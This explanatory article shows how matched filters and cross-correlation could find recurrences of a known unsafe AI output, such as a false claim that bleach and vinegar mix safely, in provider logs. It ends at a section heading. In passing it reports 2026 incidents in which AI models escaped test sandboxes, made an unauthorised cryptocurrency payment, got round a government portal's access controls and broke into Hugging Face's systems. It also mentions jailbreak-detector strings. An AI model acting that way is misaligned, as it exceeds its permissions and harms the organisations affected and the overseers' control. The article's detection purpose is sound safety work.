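# Finding repeats of a known unsafe AI output in a log with a matched filter

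## The problem: has this unsafe output occurred before or since?

A matched filter finds a known pattern in a longer, messier record. It slides a copy of the pattern, called a template, along the record one position at a time and scores how well the two agree at each position. *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters* (2022), which explains image-recognition networks in terms of matched filters, describes the aim as maximising the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far the pattern stands out from the unrelated variation around it. Radar engineers worked out the method in the 1940s, and seismologists use it to find small earthquakes in long recordings of ground motion. In principle, the record can also be text. A company that runs an AI system stores much of what the system writes, so when one of those outputs turns out to be dangerous, the company has a known pattern and a long record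 in which it may recur.

Suppose a chat assistant tells a user, "You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner." This is false, because the acid in vinegar reacts with household bleach to release chlorine, a toxic gas that damages the lungs. The provider (the company that runs the assistant) learns of the sentence from a complaint and warns the user who complained. It still has to find out who else received the same advice, in the months before the complaint or in the days since.

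A provider can rarely have people read its whole log. If the log holds a million answers of 200 words each, which is small for a popular assistant, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

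### The log and the template

The log is the stored record of what a deployed AI system has written. It helps to search the log as one long sequence, with each answer following the last, and to record separately where each conversation starts, so that a match can be traced to a particular user. The units of the sequence can be words or tokens. A token is a whole word or part of a word that a language model reads and writes as one unit. A model may handle "bleach" as one token and "can't" as two, so a sentence can have more tokens than words. The bleach sentence has 12 words.

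Those 12 words are the template, the text that someone has judged unsafe and wants to find again. The assistant's full answer may have run to 200 words, mostly harmless remarks about sponges and rinsing. A template made from the whole answer would mostly test for repeats of those remarks.

A search can also only cover logs the provider has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes a framework for investigating failures of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, lists activity logs among the evidence investigators need and recommends what developers should retain and hand over on request. The framework sorts causes into factors within the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions planted in its input; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Finding other occurrences of the output helps investigators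 tell these causes apart. Training data is a more likely cause if the bleach sentence appears 400 times in reply to ordinary questions about cleaning a bathroom than if it appears once, after a long exchange in which the user pressed for it.

### The reviews of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, large AI companies were searching their own records for past misbehaviour by their models. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news outlet Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the two companies' most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The report relies on unnamed sources. The incidents came from both internal testing and real use, and included attempts to escape sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models. Most had caused no known harm. The number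 is high partly because the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases.

OpenAI's share of this work shows how much a search of past behaviour can cost. The company was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, or 50 million gigabytes, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that the search used about 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. According to TechSpot, AI systems first filter the records for possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. None of these accounts mentions a matched filter.

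OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them dating from May or June, but it did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, a model under test made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. In another case, an OpenAI agent got round the access restrictions on an Australian health statistics portal, and the country's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined how the government had learned of it. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the department judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines. A provider with a reporting deadline has to establish quickly whether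 an incident happened once or many times.

Most of the incidents in these reviews were actions, such as using a stranger's wallet, and two agents can commit the same breach while writing quite different text. Repeats of a single false sentence are much easier to find, so they make a reasonable first test. A method that cannot find repeats of the bleach sentence is unlikely to find repeats of the wallet incident.

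### Five later sentences

Suppose that the following sentences appear elsewhere in the provider's log.

| Label | Sentence in the log | How it differs from the template |
|---|---|---|
| A | You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner. | Not at all; it is an exact copy later in the log |
| B | You can safely mix bleach and vinegar to get a stronger cleaner. | "get" replaces "make" |
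| C | You can safely mix bleach and white vinegar to make a stronger cleaner. | "white" comes in before "vinegar" |
| D | You can't safely mix bleach and vinegar to make a stronger cleaner. | "can't" replaces "can" |
| E | For a tougher cleaning solution, combine vinegar with bleach; there is no danger. | New wording and a new order |

Any of sentences A, B, C and E could put someone in hospital. Sentence D is a correct warning, and the provider would welcome more like it.

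The number of recurrences among the five depends on how the provider defines a recurrence. If a recurrence must repeat the same words, only A qualifies, and any text editor's search function can find it without a matched filter.

If it means nearly the same words, B, C and D qualify as well. B and C are near copies in the full sense, since they keep most of the words in the same order and repeat the same bad advice. Language models often vary their phrasing, so a provider that looks only for exact copies will probably miss some repeats. A related problem is finding test questions that have leaked into language models' training text. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that can do this, and it can search collections of more than a trillion tokens. Exact matching misses a leaked question if someone has added a comma or changed a number, such as changing "Alice has 8 pens" to "Alice has 5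 pens". The tool's softer matching flagged 36 cases, few enough for the researchers to check by hand. They judged 29 to be real leaks, 18 with changes such as inserted commas and 11 with changes such as a different number.

That experiment searched training data, not the output of a deployed system, but both tasks look for a known text in an enormous record. They differ in how much a small change matters, as the pens example shows. Someone looking for leaked test questions can ignore a changed number because the question is still recognisable. In advice about medicines, a changed number may turn a safe dose into a lethal one, and in sentence D, an apostrophe and one added letter turn the false claim into its opposite.

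A provider worried about injuries will usually count an output as a recurrence if it has the same content. By that definition, A, B, C and E are recurrences and D is not. Sentence E makes the template's claim in different words and names the two chemicals in the opposite order. A person can see immediately that it belongs with the others, but a procedure that compares words position by position will find very few matches.

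In the widest sense, an unsafe output recurs whenever the same kind of failure occurs. An answer assuring a user that bleach and ammonia are safe together would count, although it makes a different claim about a different mixture, and so perhaps would any confident falsehood about household chemicals. OpenAI searched for recurrences in roughly this sense after July 2026, when its models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a retrospective review of the models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs. The company used AI monitors, adjusted to catch more of the types of behaviour the incident had revealed, regardless of the wording of any one message.

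### Missed recurrences and false alarms

A search can miss a true recurrence or flag something that is not one, which is a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of true recurrences that the search flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other outputs that it flags. If the log holds 40 true recurrences and the search flags 30 of them, the detection rate is 75 per cent, regardless of how many false alarms it raises.

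Neither rate means anything until the provider decides what counts as a recurrence. Someone looking for repeats of the dangerous claim would count flagging sentence D as a false alarm and passing over E as a serious miss, while someone looking for near copies would count both results as correct. Two people could therefore run the same search on the same log and correctly report quite different detection rates.

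Missed recurrences and false alarms also have different consequences. If the search misses a recurrence, someone who has read the advice about bleach never receives a correction, and the provider may in good faith tell a regulator that the sentence appeared once when it appeared 50 times. A false alarm mostly wastes a reviewer's time, though in live monitoring it can be more disruptive. Under OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts, which concern its models' behaviour during training and testing, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. A search of an old log has no such deadline, so a provider can tolerate more false alarms, up to the number that its reviewers can read.

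### Searching for a known case and judging harm

A search for repeats of a known unsafe output starts from that output and measures only how closely each stretch of the log resembles it, not whether either is harmful. A harm classifier, by contrast, is a model trained to decide whether a piece of text is, for example, toxic or misleading, and it doesn't need an example of the particular output.

*garak* (2024) describes a tool for probing language models for weaknesses. Some of its detectors look for fixed strings, such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken", which show that a known trick for getting round a model's restrictions has worked. Others are trained classifiers for toxicity or misleading claims. According to the paper, the fixed strings catch a single known problem and do not carry over to new ones. OpenAI has searched past conversations without starting from a known case.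 Its alignment blog describes asking AI judges to find old ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and to work out whether the assistant had done something to cause it. The search covered only conversations from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models.

The narrower search can be useful even when the provider has a good classifier. If a classifier was already running when the assistant wrote the bleach sentence, it failed to block the sentence and will probably fail to block an exact copy. A search that starts from the sentence does not depend on the classifier's output. However, a search that compares words will tend to flag sentence D, which a competent classifier would pass as sound advice.

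### The state of the evidence

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a matched filter over a log of AI-written text and measured what it found. Two papers from 2026 describe methods that could be confused with this one. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tests a "Full-Log Correlator", which gathers the incoming messages from every session into one chronological log, gives the whole log to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asks it to identify attacks spread across several sessions. The correlator does not slide a template along the log, as a matched filter would.

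*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) is closer mathematically. It looks for signs of tampering in a forecasting model's training data by scoring how well a template, scaled to a standard size, matches the data at different points. The data are series of numbers rather than text. Daily cycles make such series repeat even without tampering, so the method counts only repetition that exceeds what is normal for the time of day. A similar precaution would matter for text, because phrases like "You can safely" open many harmless sentences.

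Evidence on how a matched filter would perform on an AI log therefore has to come from other fields. Detection theory predicts how often a filter will miss a repeat or raise a false alarm under stated assumptions about the noise. Work on string matching covers inserted and altered words, and experiments show how rewording affects text filters and search engines. Seismology offers the closest practical parallel, since seismologists also start with one known event and search a long continuous record for repeats.

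## Sliding cross-correlation and the matched filter

We must convert the bleach sentence into a row of numbers before we can correlate it with a log, and choosing the conversion rule raises separate problems. A four-number template is enough to show how the sliding comparison works. Let the template be s = (1, −1, 1, 1) and the record be x = (0, 0, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The template appears once in the record, starting at the record's third value.

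Lay the template over the start of the record, multiply each template value by the record value beneath it, and add up the products. The sum is the score at lag 0, where the lag is the position in the record at which the template starts, counting from zero. Then move the template along by one and repeat. In symbols, the score at lag k is

c[k] = Σ s[j] x[k + j], summed over j = 0, 1, 2, 3.

These sums of products, taken over all lags, are the cross-correlation of the template with the record.

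| Lag | Record values under the template | Products | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, −1, 1 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 |
| 3 | −1, 1, 1, 0 | −1 − 1 + 1 + 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

The peak is at lag 2, where the copy begins. Every product is positive at that lag because negative values in the template line up with negative values in the record. At the other lags, positive and negative products largely cancel. The peak score of 4 equals the template's energy, the sum of its squared values.

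If each word became a single number, a laptop could score the million-answer log imagined earlier in seconds. The log has 200 million words, and a 12-word template would need 12 multiplications per lag, or about 2.4 billion in all. For long templates, the fast Fourier transform is a faster way to compute the scores at all lags together. According to IEEE's *Matched filters*, it cuts the work from roughly N² steps to N log N for signals of length N.

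### Correcting for loud stretches

A raw score depends on both the size and the pattern of the numbers in the record. Suppose the record also contains the stretch (5, 5, 5, 5), which doesn't have the template's pattern. Its score is 5 − 5 + 5 + 5 = 10, more than twice the score of the true match. Such a stretch would be a loud passage in a sound recording or a bright patch in a photograph.

The usual fix is to normalise each score by dividing it by the square root of the template's energy and by the square root of the energy of the stretch beneath it. The true match then scores 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, and the loud stretch scores 10 / (2 × 10) = 0.5. No stretch can score above 1, and a stretch scores exactly 1 only if it is the template multiplied by a positive number. For example, the faint copy (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a raw score of 0.4 but a normalised score of 1. A stretch of all zeros would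 require dividing by zero, so a program needs a rule for it, such as giving it a score of zero.

In *Template matching*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on image processing, Girod recommends subtracting the mean before matching to avoid a bias towards bright areas. The template's mean is 0.5, so subtracting it gives (0.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0.5), and the flat stretch of fives now scores zero. Division by local energy is still needed, because a single spike, (9, 0, 0, 0), scores 4.5 against the new template, while the true match scores 3.

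### Correlation, convolution and filtering

Engineers often describe a matched filter as a convolution, which is nearly the same calculation as cross-correlation but reverses one of the two sequences. A filter in this sense is a device or program that takes in a record one value at a time and outputs a weighted sum of the most recent values. It multiplies the newest value by the first weight, the one before it by the second, and so on, so it applies the weights to the record in reverse order. To calculate the cross-correlation with s, an engineer must therefore load the filter with s backwards, here (1, 1, −1, 1), so that the two reversals cancel. *Matched Filtering*, a page from an online signal-processing textbook, describes the flip as what turns convolution into sliding cross-correlation.

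Without the flip, convolving the example record with the template gives (−2, 3, 0, −1, 2) at the five positions where the two fully overlap. The true location scores 0 and the highest score is one position too early, so the search returns the wrong location. *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters* shows the same problem with an L-shaped pattern in a small grid of black and white squares, where cross-correlation peaks on the L but plain convolution misses it.

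A real filter's output also lags the match. It peaks only when the whole pattern has arrived, so the copy that starts at position 2 produces a peak at position 5. Anyone tracing a match back to a conversation has to subtract that delay.

A matched filter uses the weights that make a known pattern stand out as much as possible from noise. Under the simplest kind of noise, those weights are the template itself. Matched filtering is then the same as cross-correlation, but the two differ under other kinds of noise.

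### A fixed calculation

The matched filter needs no training because the template supplies its weights. The same inputs give the same scores each time, apart from tiny rounding differences between programs, so a regulator who has the log, the template and the settings can repeat a provider's search and check the result. A language model that reads the log and picks out repeats may give different answers on two runs. The filter can still miss a recurrence, and it will miss the same one whenever the search is repeated with the same settings.

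Gravitational-wave astronomers search long detector recordings for faint signals whose shapes they can calculate in advance, so they have closely compared the matched filter with searches that learn a scoring function from labelled examples of signals and noise. *A Fast and Scalable Transformer Pipeline for Binary Black Hole Detection* (2026) contrasts the two. A learned search's score has no built-in statistical meaning, so researchers have to run its network on background noise to establish what counts as a high score.

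Yan, Avagyan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* that matched filtering with a set of templates is equivalent to a neural network whose weights come directly from the templates. Such a network works before any training, and training can improve it. In tests with real detector data and artificially added signals, their trained networks beat the matched filter at false-alarm rates above 0.005 per cent. Training produced a larger gain in the digit-recognition experiment in *Demystifying CNNs*. Ten fixed templates, each the average of many handwritten examples of one digit, identified 57 per cent of test images correctly, and adjusting the templates by training raised the figure to 90 per cent. Fixed templates do worst on patterns that vary a great deal, as handwritten digits do.

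### Wartime origins

More than one radar researcher can claim credit for the matched filter. Dwight North set out the theory in a report for RCA Laboratories dated 25 June 1943. According to Blake (1963), in *Preface to North paper*, the report was classified during the war and only became readily available to engineers when it was reprinted in 1963. Kay and Rangaswamy (2012), in *The ubiquitous matched filter*, credit David Middleton and J. H. Van Vleck, whose 1946 paper grew out of work Middleton had done in 1943.

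In *Information theory and the design of radar receivers*, Philip Woodward (1951) asked how probable each possible echo delay was, given the received waveform, and found that the answer led automatically to the filter of Van Vleck and Middleton. Zadeh and Ragazzini (1952) extended North's theory to noise that is stronger at some frequencies than at others.

Most engineers learned the subject from George Turin's 1960 tutorial, *An Introduction to Matched Filters*. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Turin (1983) recalled that secrecy had kept research groups from sharing results and that engineers could barely build the filters the theory required with the electronics of the early 1950s. He wrote that "little of what I wrote about was original with me" and credited the tutorial's success to its being the first open survey of many people's work.

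### Deriving the best weights

Suppose that the template lies at the correct lag and that the record beneath it is x = s + n, the pattern plus noise with an average of zero. A linear filter multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. If h is the list of weights, written in the same order as the template, the output is h·x, where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add". Because x is a sum, the output splits in two:

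h·x = h·s + h·n.

The pattern contributes h·s, which is the same every time, while h·n changes with the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the square of the pattern's contribution with the average square of the noise's contribution:

SNR = (h·s)² / (h·Rh).

Here R is the noise covariance matrix. Its diagonal gives the variance of the noise at each position, and its other entries measure how much the noise at two positions tends to rise and fall together. White noise is uncorrelated between positions and has the same variance, σ², at each one, so the denominator is σ² times the energy of the weights.

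For the earlier template in white noise with σ² = 1, a filter with weights (1, 1, 1, 1), which adds up the record, has a ratio of 2² / 4 = 1. Using the template as the weights gives 4² / 4 = 4.

To show that no other weights do better, the usual proof relies on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For any two lists of numbers a and b of equal length,

(a·b)² ≤ (a·a)(b·b),

and for non-zero lists the two sides are equal only when one list is a multiple of the other. Girod's slides apply it to a = R^½ h and b = R^−½ s, where R^½ is the matrix that gives R when multiplied by itself and R^−½ is its inverse. In a·b the two powers of R cancel and leave h·s. The other products are a·a = h·Rh and b·b = s·R⁻¹s. Dividing both sides by h·Rh gives

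SNR ≤ s·R⁻¹s.

The ratio reaches this limit when a is a multiple of b, which means that **h is proportional to R⁻¹s**. These are the matched-filter weights. Multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the ratio, because it scales the pattern's contribution and the noise equally.

In white noise, R⁻¹ only divides by σ², so the best weights are the template itself, and the best attainable output signal-to-noise ratio is the template's energy divided by σ². Two patterns with equal energy are therefore equally easy to detect, whatever their shapes, as Tertinek (2004) points out in *Optimum Detection of Deterministic and Random Signals*. In a worked example in *Introduction to matched filters* (2002), a report on geophysical signals, a pattern with more energy was easier to detect than a shorter one at the same input signal-to-noise ratio. A template of twelve ones and minus ones has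 three times the energy of a template of four, so a full sentence should stand out better than a short phrase if the whole sentence recurs.

### Whitening

When the noise is not white, R⁻¹ changes the weights. If the noise at the last of the four positions has a variance of 9 while the variance at the others stays at 1, plain correlation still gives that position full weight, and its ratio falls from 4 to 16 / 12, or about 1.3. The matched filter uses the weights (1, −1, 1, 1/9), so it relies mostly on the three less noisy positions and reaches a ratio of about 3.1.

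Correlation in the noise also affects how easily a pattern can be detected. If the noise has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, those values usually rise and fall together. The pattern (1, 1) is hard to distinguish from this noise, and its best signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.05. The pattern (1, −1) has the same energy, but the noise rarely takes that shape, so its best ratio is 20. Both patterns would reach 2 in white noise.

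Whitening does the same calculation in two steps. The first applies R^−½ to both the record and the template, which evens out the variance of the record's noise and removes its correlations. The second cross-correlates the two results to give the matched-filter score. This plays down what is common in the background and emphasises what is distinctive about the template. In an image example in Girod's slides, plain template matching gives two wrong objects scores of 0.92, against 1.00 for the right one. The matched filter, which accounts for the surrounding clutter, lowers the wrong objects' scores to 0.64 and 0.73.

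Whitening requires estimating R from ordinary stretches of the record. The method still involves no training in the machine-learning sense, but a provider that re-estimates R from a different month's log will get slightly different scores.

### What "optimal" assumes

The proof above shows that no linear filter achieves a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the matched filter when a pattern of known shape is added to noise with a known covariance. Textbooks often call the matched filter optimal, but the proof supports only this narrower statement, and each of its conditions can fail.

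*On the Ability of Deep Learning to Detect Signals with Unknown Parameters* (Anders, Kothari and Buehrer, 2025) treats the matched filter as an upper bound on any detector's performance in white Gaussian noise, and notes that it assumes perfect knowledge of every sample of the signal. Small errors in the template can sharply reduce the signal-to-noise ratio. If a four-sample template such as (1, −1, 1, −1) has one wrong sign, its output for the true pattern drops from 4 to 2. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the square of the output, so it falls by three quarters.

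In a planned search for magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, the shape of the signal depends on the particle's speed and path, so one template doesn't fit every signal well. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Neural Network based Level-1 Trigger for the Magnetic Monopole Search*, calculated that a template for a particle at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light loses 55.6 per cent of the signal-to-noise ratio when the particle is a hundred times faster. They therefore built a bank of 113 templates and scored every stretch of the recording against all of them. A larger bank isn't always better, because each extra template makes it more likely that noise will score highly somewhere. Keeping the false-alarm rate steady may then require a higher threshold, which misses some real signals.

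The derivation also assumes that the pattern and the noise add together, as a faint echo and radio static do. This assumption fits text much less well, because a new word replaces an old one.

The noise covariance must also be correct and stay the same along the record. Instrument noise often violates this condition. Röver (2011), in *A Student-t based filter for robust signal detection*, describes how brief, loud disturbances in gravitational-wave detectors set off the matched filter even though they look little like the signal. Röver's alternative allows for more frequent extreme values and detected more simulated signals in real detector noise than the standard filter did. Dividing by local energy, as in the example with the fives, is another way to handle uneven loudness. It is often sensible, but it changes the score, so the proof for the plain matched filter no longer applies.

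Finally, the proof compares only linear filters. A nonlinear method might, for instance, cap extreme values before summing. Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, tested a nonlinear method on magnetic sensor data with irregular spikes. They trained a small neural network on noise alone to transform the data, then applied a detector built on conventional theory. The combined method beat standard detectors by a wide margin. Whitening could not have closed the gap, because a linear transformation removes correlations but can leave more complicated dependencies, such as those in correlated noise with occasional outliers that don't share the correlation.

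### What Gaussian noise adds

The guarantee becomes much stronger if the noise is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve, with joint probabilities fixed entirely by their means and covariance. A detector can then ask how many times more probable the observed values are if the pattern is present than if there is only noise. This number is the likelihood ratio. In white Gaussian noise its logarithm is

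(s·x − ½ s·s) / σ².

Everything here except s·x is fixed in advance, so ranking stretches of the record by likelihood ratio gives the same order as ranking them by correlation with the template. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, flagging the highest likelihood ratios gives the greatest possible detection rate for any given false-alarm rate. Correlation is therefore the best detector in this setting, even among nonlinear ones. For Gaussian noise that is not white, the same argument leads to the whitened score, s·R⁻¹x. Tertinek notes that when the noise is not Gaussian, the matched filter still has the best signal-to-noise ratio of any linear filter but is no longer guaranteed to have the best detection rate.

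The two meanings of "optimal" are easy to confuse. *On the calculation of p-values for quadratic statistics in Pulsar Timing Arrays* (2025) discusses the "optimal statistic" that astronomers use to look for gravitational waves in the timing of pulsars, which are regularly flashing stars. This statistic maximises a signal-to-noise ratio but is not optimal in the Neyman-Pearson sense.

Even in perfect Gaussian noise, the lemma applies directly only when the signal's position is known, and in a log search it is unknown. The standard approach is to calculate the score at every lag and take the largest, as *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) describes for signals with an unknown arrival time. Röver calls this approach often effective but not optimal in general.

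Taking the largest score can misrank records when the pattern could be in more than one place. Suppose that a pattern with energy 4 appears, if at all, at one of two equally likely and non-overlapping places, in white Gaussian noise with σ² = 1. One record scores 3 at both places, and another scores 3.2 at one and 0 at the other. The largest score ranks the second record higher. The likelihood ratio, which averages over both places, is about 2.7 for the first record and 1.7 for the second, so the first is better evidence that the pattern is present somewhere. Ye and colleagues found a similar loss in practice. When they replaced the largest of their 113 template scores with a small neural network that combined all of them, the average net share of simulated monopoles detected rose from 6.72 to 8.79 per cent, with the same amount of data stored.

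This matters less to a provider that wants to locate individual repeats than to someone who only wants to know whether the log contains one. But the search covers millions of positions, and unrelated text could resemble the known output by chance at any of them. A guarantee about a single, known position does not account for this.

Researchers use the matched filter even when its assumptions don't hold. *Compact binary coalescences* (2024), a review of gravitational-wave astronomy, describes it as "only the first of many tools required" for real data. Detecting animal calls is harder, because an animal rarely makes exactly the same sound twice and the background noise is seldom Gaussian. For those reasons, PAMGuard's *Matched Filter*, a help page for acoustic monitoring software, describes the detector as "rarely optimal". The software still includes it, and the user supplies a short recording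 of a typical call as the template.

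## Turning text into numbers that can be correlated

A matched filter works on numbers, so the words in a log of AI answers have to be converted first. The token numbers in a language model's vocabulary are unsuitable for this because correlating them gives meaningless scores, even though a log may already store each answer as a row of them.

### Why token numbers fail

If the template is "bleach and vinegar" and the vocabulary numbers those words 7, 2 and 5, an exact copy scores 7×7 + 2×2 + 5×5 = 78. If "water" is number 9, "bleach and water" scores 7×7 + 2×2 + 5×9 = 98, which is higher than the exact copy's score. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 entries, and the words with the largest numbers would dominate the scores.

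Normalising, which dealt with the loud stretch of fives, gives the exact copy the top score of 1 but leaves the rest of the ranking arbitrary. Suppose "open", "the" and "window" are numbered 14, 4 and 10. Each number is twice the template's number in the same position, so "open the window" also scores 1, although it shares no words with the template. The numbers are only labels, so word 14 is not twice word 7 in the way that a pixel with a value of 14 is twice as bright as one with a value of 7.

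Geneticists faced this problem when they began applying signal processing to DNA, which they write as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. *ML-DSP*, a paper on classifying genomes, compares 13 rules for converting the letters to numbers. The string CGAT becomes (1, 3, 2, 0) under one rule, (58, 78, 70, 6) under another and (1, −1, −1, 1) under a third.

Even a more sophisticated way of assigning numbers to letters can hide a real resemblance. Shu and Li (2014), in *Hypercomplex Cross-correlation of DNA Sequences*, discuss a rule that gives each letter a complex number, where A and T are negatives of each other, as are G and C. This rule needs only one correlation, but each letter that lines up with its negative subtracts one from the score. A stretch with five matches and three such mismatches therefore scores 2, and its peak can disappear.

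### One-hot encoding and the match count

One-hot encoding avoids these problems by giving each item in the vocabulary its own sequence of zeros and ones. The sequence for "bleach" has a 1 at each position where the log contains "bleach" and a 0 everywhere else. The template is encoded the same way. The search correlates the template's "bleach" sequence with the log's, does the same for every other item, and adds the results.

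Let P be the template, with m words, and T the log. For a word a, let P_a[j] be 1 if the template has a at position j and 0 otherwise, and define T_a in the same way for the log. The score at lag k is

c[k] = Σ P_a[j] T_a[k + j], summed over all words a and over j = 0, …, m − 1.

Each product is 1 if both the template and the log have word a at the positions being compared, and 0 otherwise. If the two words at a position are the same, exactly one item in the vocabulary contributes a 1. If they differ, none does. The sum is therefore the number of positions at which the words match:

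**c[k] = m − (the Hamming distance between the template and the stretch at lag k).**

The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. *Computing convolution on grammar-compressed text* (Tanaka et al., 2013) describes using convolution to compute this distance as a classic result and traces it to a 1974 paper by Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson.

Sentence A, the exact copy, scores 12 out of 12. Sentence B, with "get" in place of "make", scores 11. Sentence D, the correct warning, also scores 11 because "can't" replaces a single word. The extra word in sentence C shifts every word after it, so comparing it requires edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into another) or another method that allows for shifts.

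In this encoding, each position holds one word and contributes a single 1. Every 12-word stretch therefore has an energy of 12, so none is louder than another. Normalising divides every score by 12, which doesn't change the ranking.

The provider still has to decide what counts as the same word. A program that treats "cleaner." and "cleaner" as different will miss a match whenever the punctuation changes, so it usually makes sense to remove punctuation at the ends of words and convert the text to lower case. The choice between words and tokens also affects the score. If the model splits "can't" into two tokens and keeps the other words whole, sentence D has an extra token near the start, and its best score is 10, from the ten words after "can't".

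One-hot encoding also treats all different words as equally different, so "get" is no closer to "make" than "giraffe" is. A provider can edit the template by hand to count similar words as matches. For example, putting a 1 at the ninth position in both the "make" and the "get" sequences raises sentence B's score to 12. Similarly, *Identification of CpG islands in DNA sequences using statistically optimal null filters* uses a single sequence that has a 1 wherever the DNA has either a C or a G.

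Shu and Li show why such flexibility can help. They searched a human gene for the TATA box, a short pattern that helps mark where a cell starts reading a gene. Three of its eight positions allow either of two letters, and each allowed letter earned half a point. An exact search found nothing, but correlation found two places that scored 5.5 out of 6.5. One was the site that experiments had already identified.

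### Wildcards and random codes

Arbitrary labels do work for one purpose. Porat and Efremenko (2018), in *Approximating General Metric Distances Between a Pattern and a Text*, describe a method that adds up squared differences instead of products:

Σ (P[j] − T[k + j])², summed over j.

Here P[j] and T[k + j] are the word numbers themselves. The sum is zero only if every word matches, whatever numbers the words are assigned. Multiplying out the square gives P² − 2PT + T². Summed over j, the middle term is a cross-correlation, which the fast Fourier transform can compute at every lag. The other two terms need only sums of squares.

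Values above zero are no more meaningful than before. In the earlier example, "bleach and water" gets 16 because 5 and 9 differ by 4. If "wine" is number 6, "bleach and wine" gets only 1, even though it also has one wrong word.

The method can handle wildcards, positions where any word will do. The program multiplies each squared difference by 0 at a wildcard and by 1 elsewhere. Clifford and Clifford (2006) used squared differences to find patterns with wildcards in order n log m steps, where n is the length of the log and m is the length of the pattern, whatever the vocabulary size. A provider that searched for "You can safely mix bleach and [any word] to make a stronger cleaner" would find the same claim about ammonia, which is just as dangerous, but also harmless advice about bleach and water.

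Porat and Efremenko add a second sum in which each term is also multiplied by its position j. If exactly one word differs, dividing the second sum by the first gives that word's position. Counting from zero, the result is 8 for sentence B, the position of "make", and 1 for sentence D, the position of "can". A reviewer could use this to sort near copies by the word that changed and look first at changes to words like "can". The program has to check each answer, because two or more mismatches can produce a misleading position.

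Another shortcut is to estimate the match count. In *An Algorithm for Estimating all Matches Between Two Strings*, Atallah, Chyzak and Dumas assign each symbol a random point on a circle in the complex plane, so that two identical symbols always contribute 1 to the correlation and two different symbols contribute a random value that averages zero. One correlation then estimates the match count, however large the vocabulary is. Repeating this with k new sets of random points and averaging the results makes the estimate more accurate.

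The standard deviation of the estimate is at most (m − c)/√k, where c is the true number of matches, so an exact copy has no error. With 25 repetitions, the standard deviation is at most 0.2 for sentence B and at most 2.4 for a stretch with no matches. The errors are largest for stretches with few matches, where they usually do the least harm, since a stretch with no matches would have to be overestimated by 11 to be confused with sentence B.

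Atallah and colleagues tested the method on genes, music and literature in several languages. It worked well with only three repetitions when the pattern was longer than about 32 or 64 characters. The bleach sentence has 65 characters, so it is just long enough if the program compares letters, but it has only 12 words, which is rather short if the program compares words.

### Does the matched-filter proof apply to text?

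The match count is a form of cross-correlation, which is the matched filter when the noise is white. The match count may not be the best score for text, because text violates most of the assumptions behind the proof that the matched filter is optimal.

The proof requires noise that is added to the pattern, but a changed word replaces the original. When the assistant writes "get" instead of "make", the "make" sequence loses a 1 and the "get" sequence gains one. This "noise" depends on which word is replaced, and an exact copy has none.

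The noise is also not white, because word frequencies are very uneven. If a word makes up a share p of the log, its sequence of zeros and ones has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a word that makes up a twentieth of the text and about 0.000001 for a word that occurs once in a million. The values don't follow a bell curve, and neighbouring words are not independent. For instance, "make" follows "to" much more often than it would by chance.

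Whitening the one-hot sequences would correct for their uneven variance. If we ignore the links between neighbouring words, it gives 1/p − 1 points for a match on a word with frequency p and takes off one point for a mismatch. These weights are far too extreme. Suppose that the template's six common words ("you", "can", "and", "to", "make" and "a") each make up 1 per cent of the log, that "safely", "mix", "vinegar", "stronger" and "cleaner" each occur once in 100,000 words, and that "bleach" occurs once in a million. A stretch that shares only "bleach" with the template would score about 1,000,000, while a stretch that shares the other 11 words would score about 500,000.

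### Weighting words by rarity

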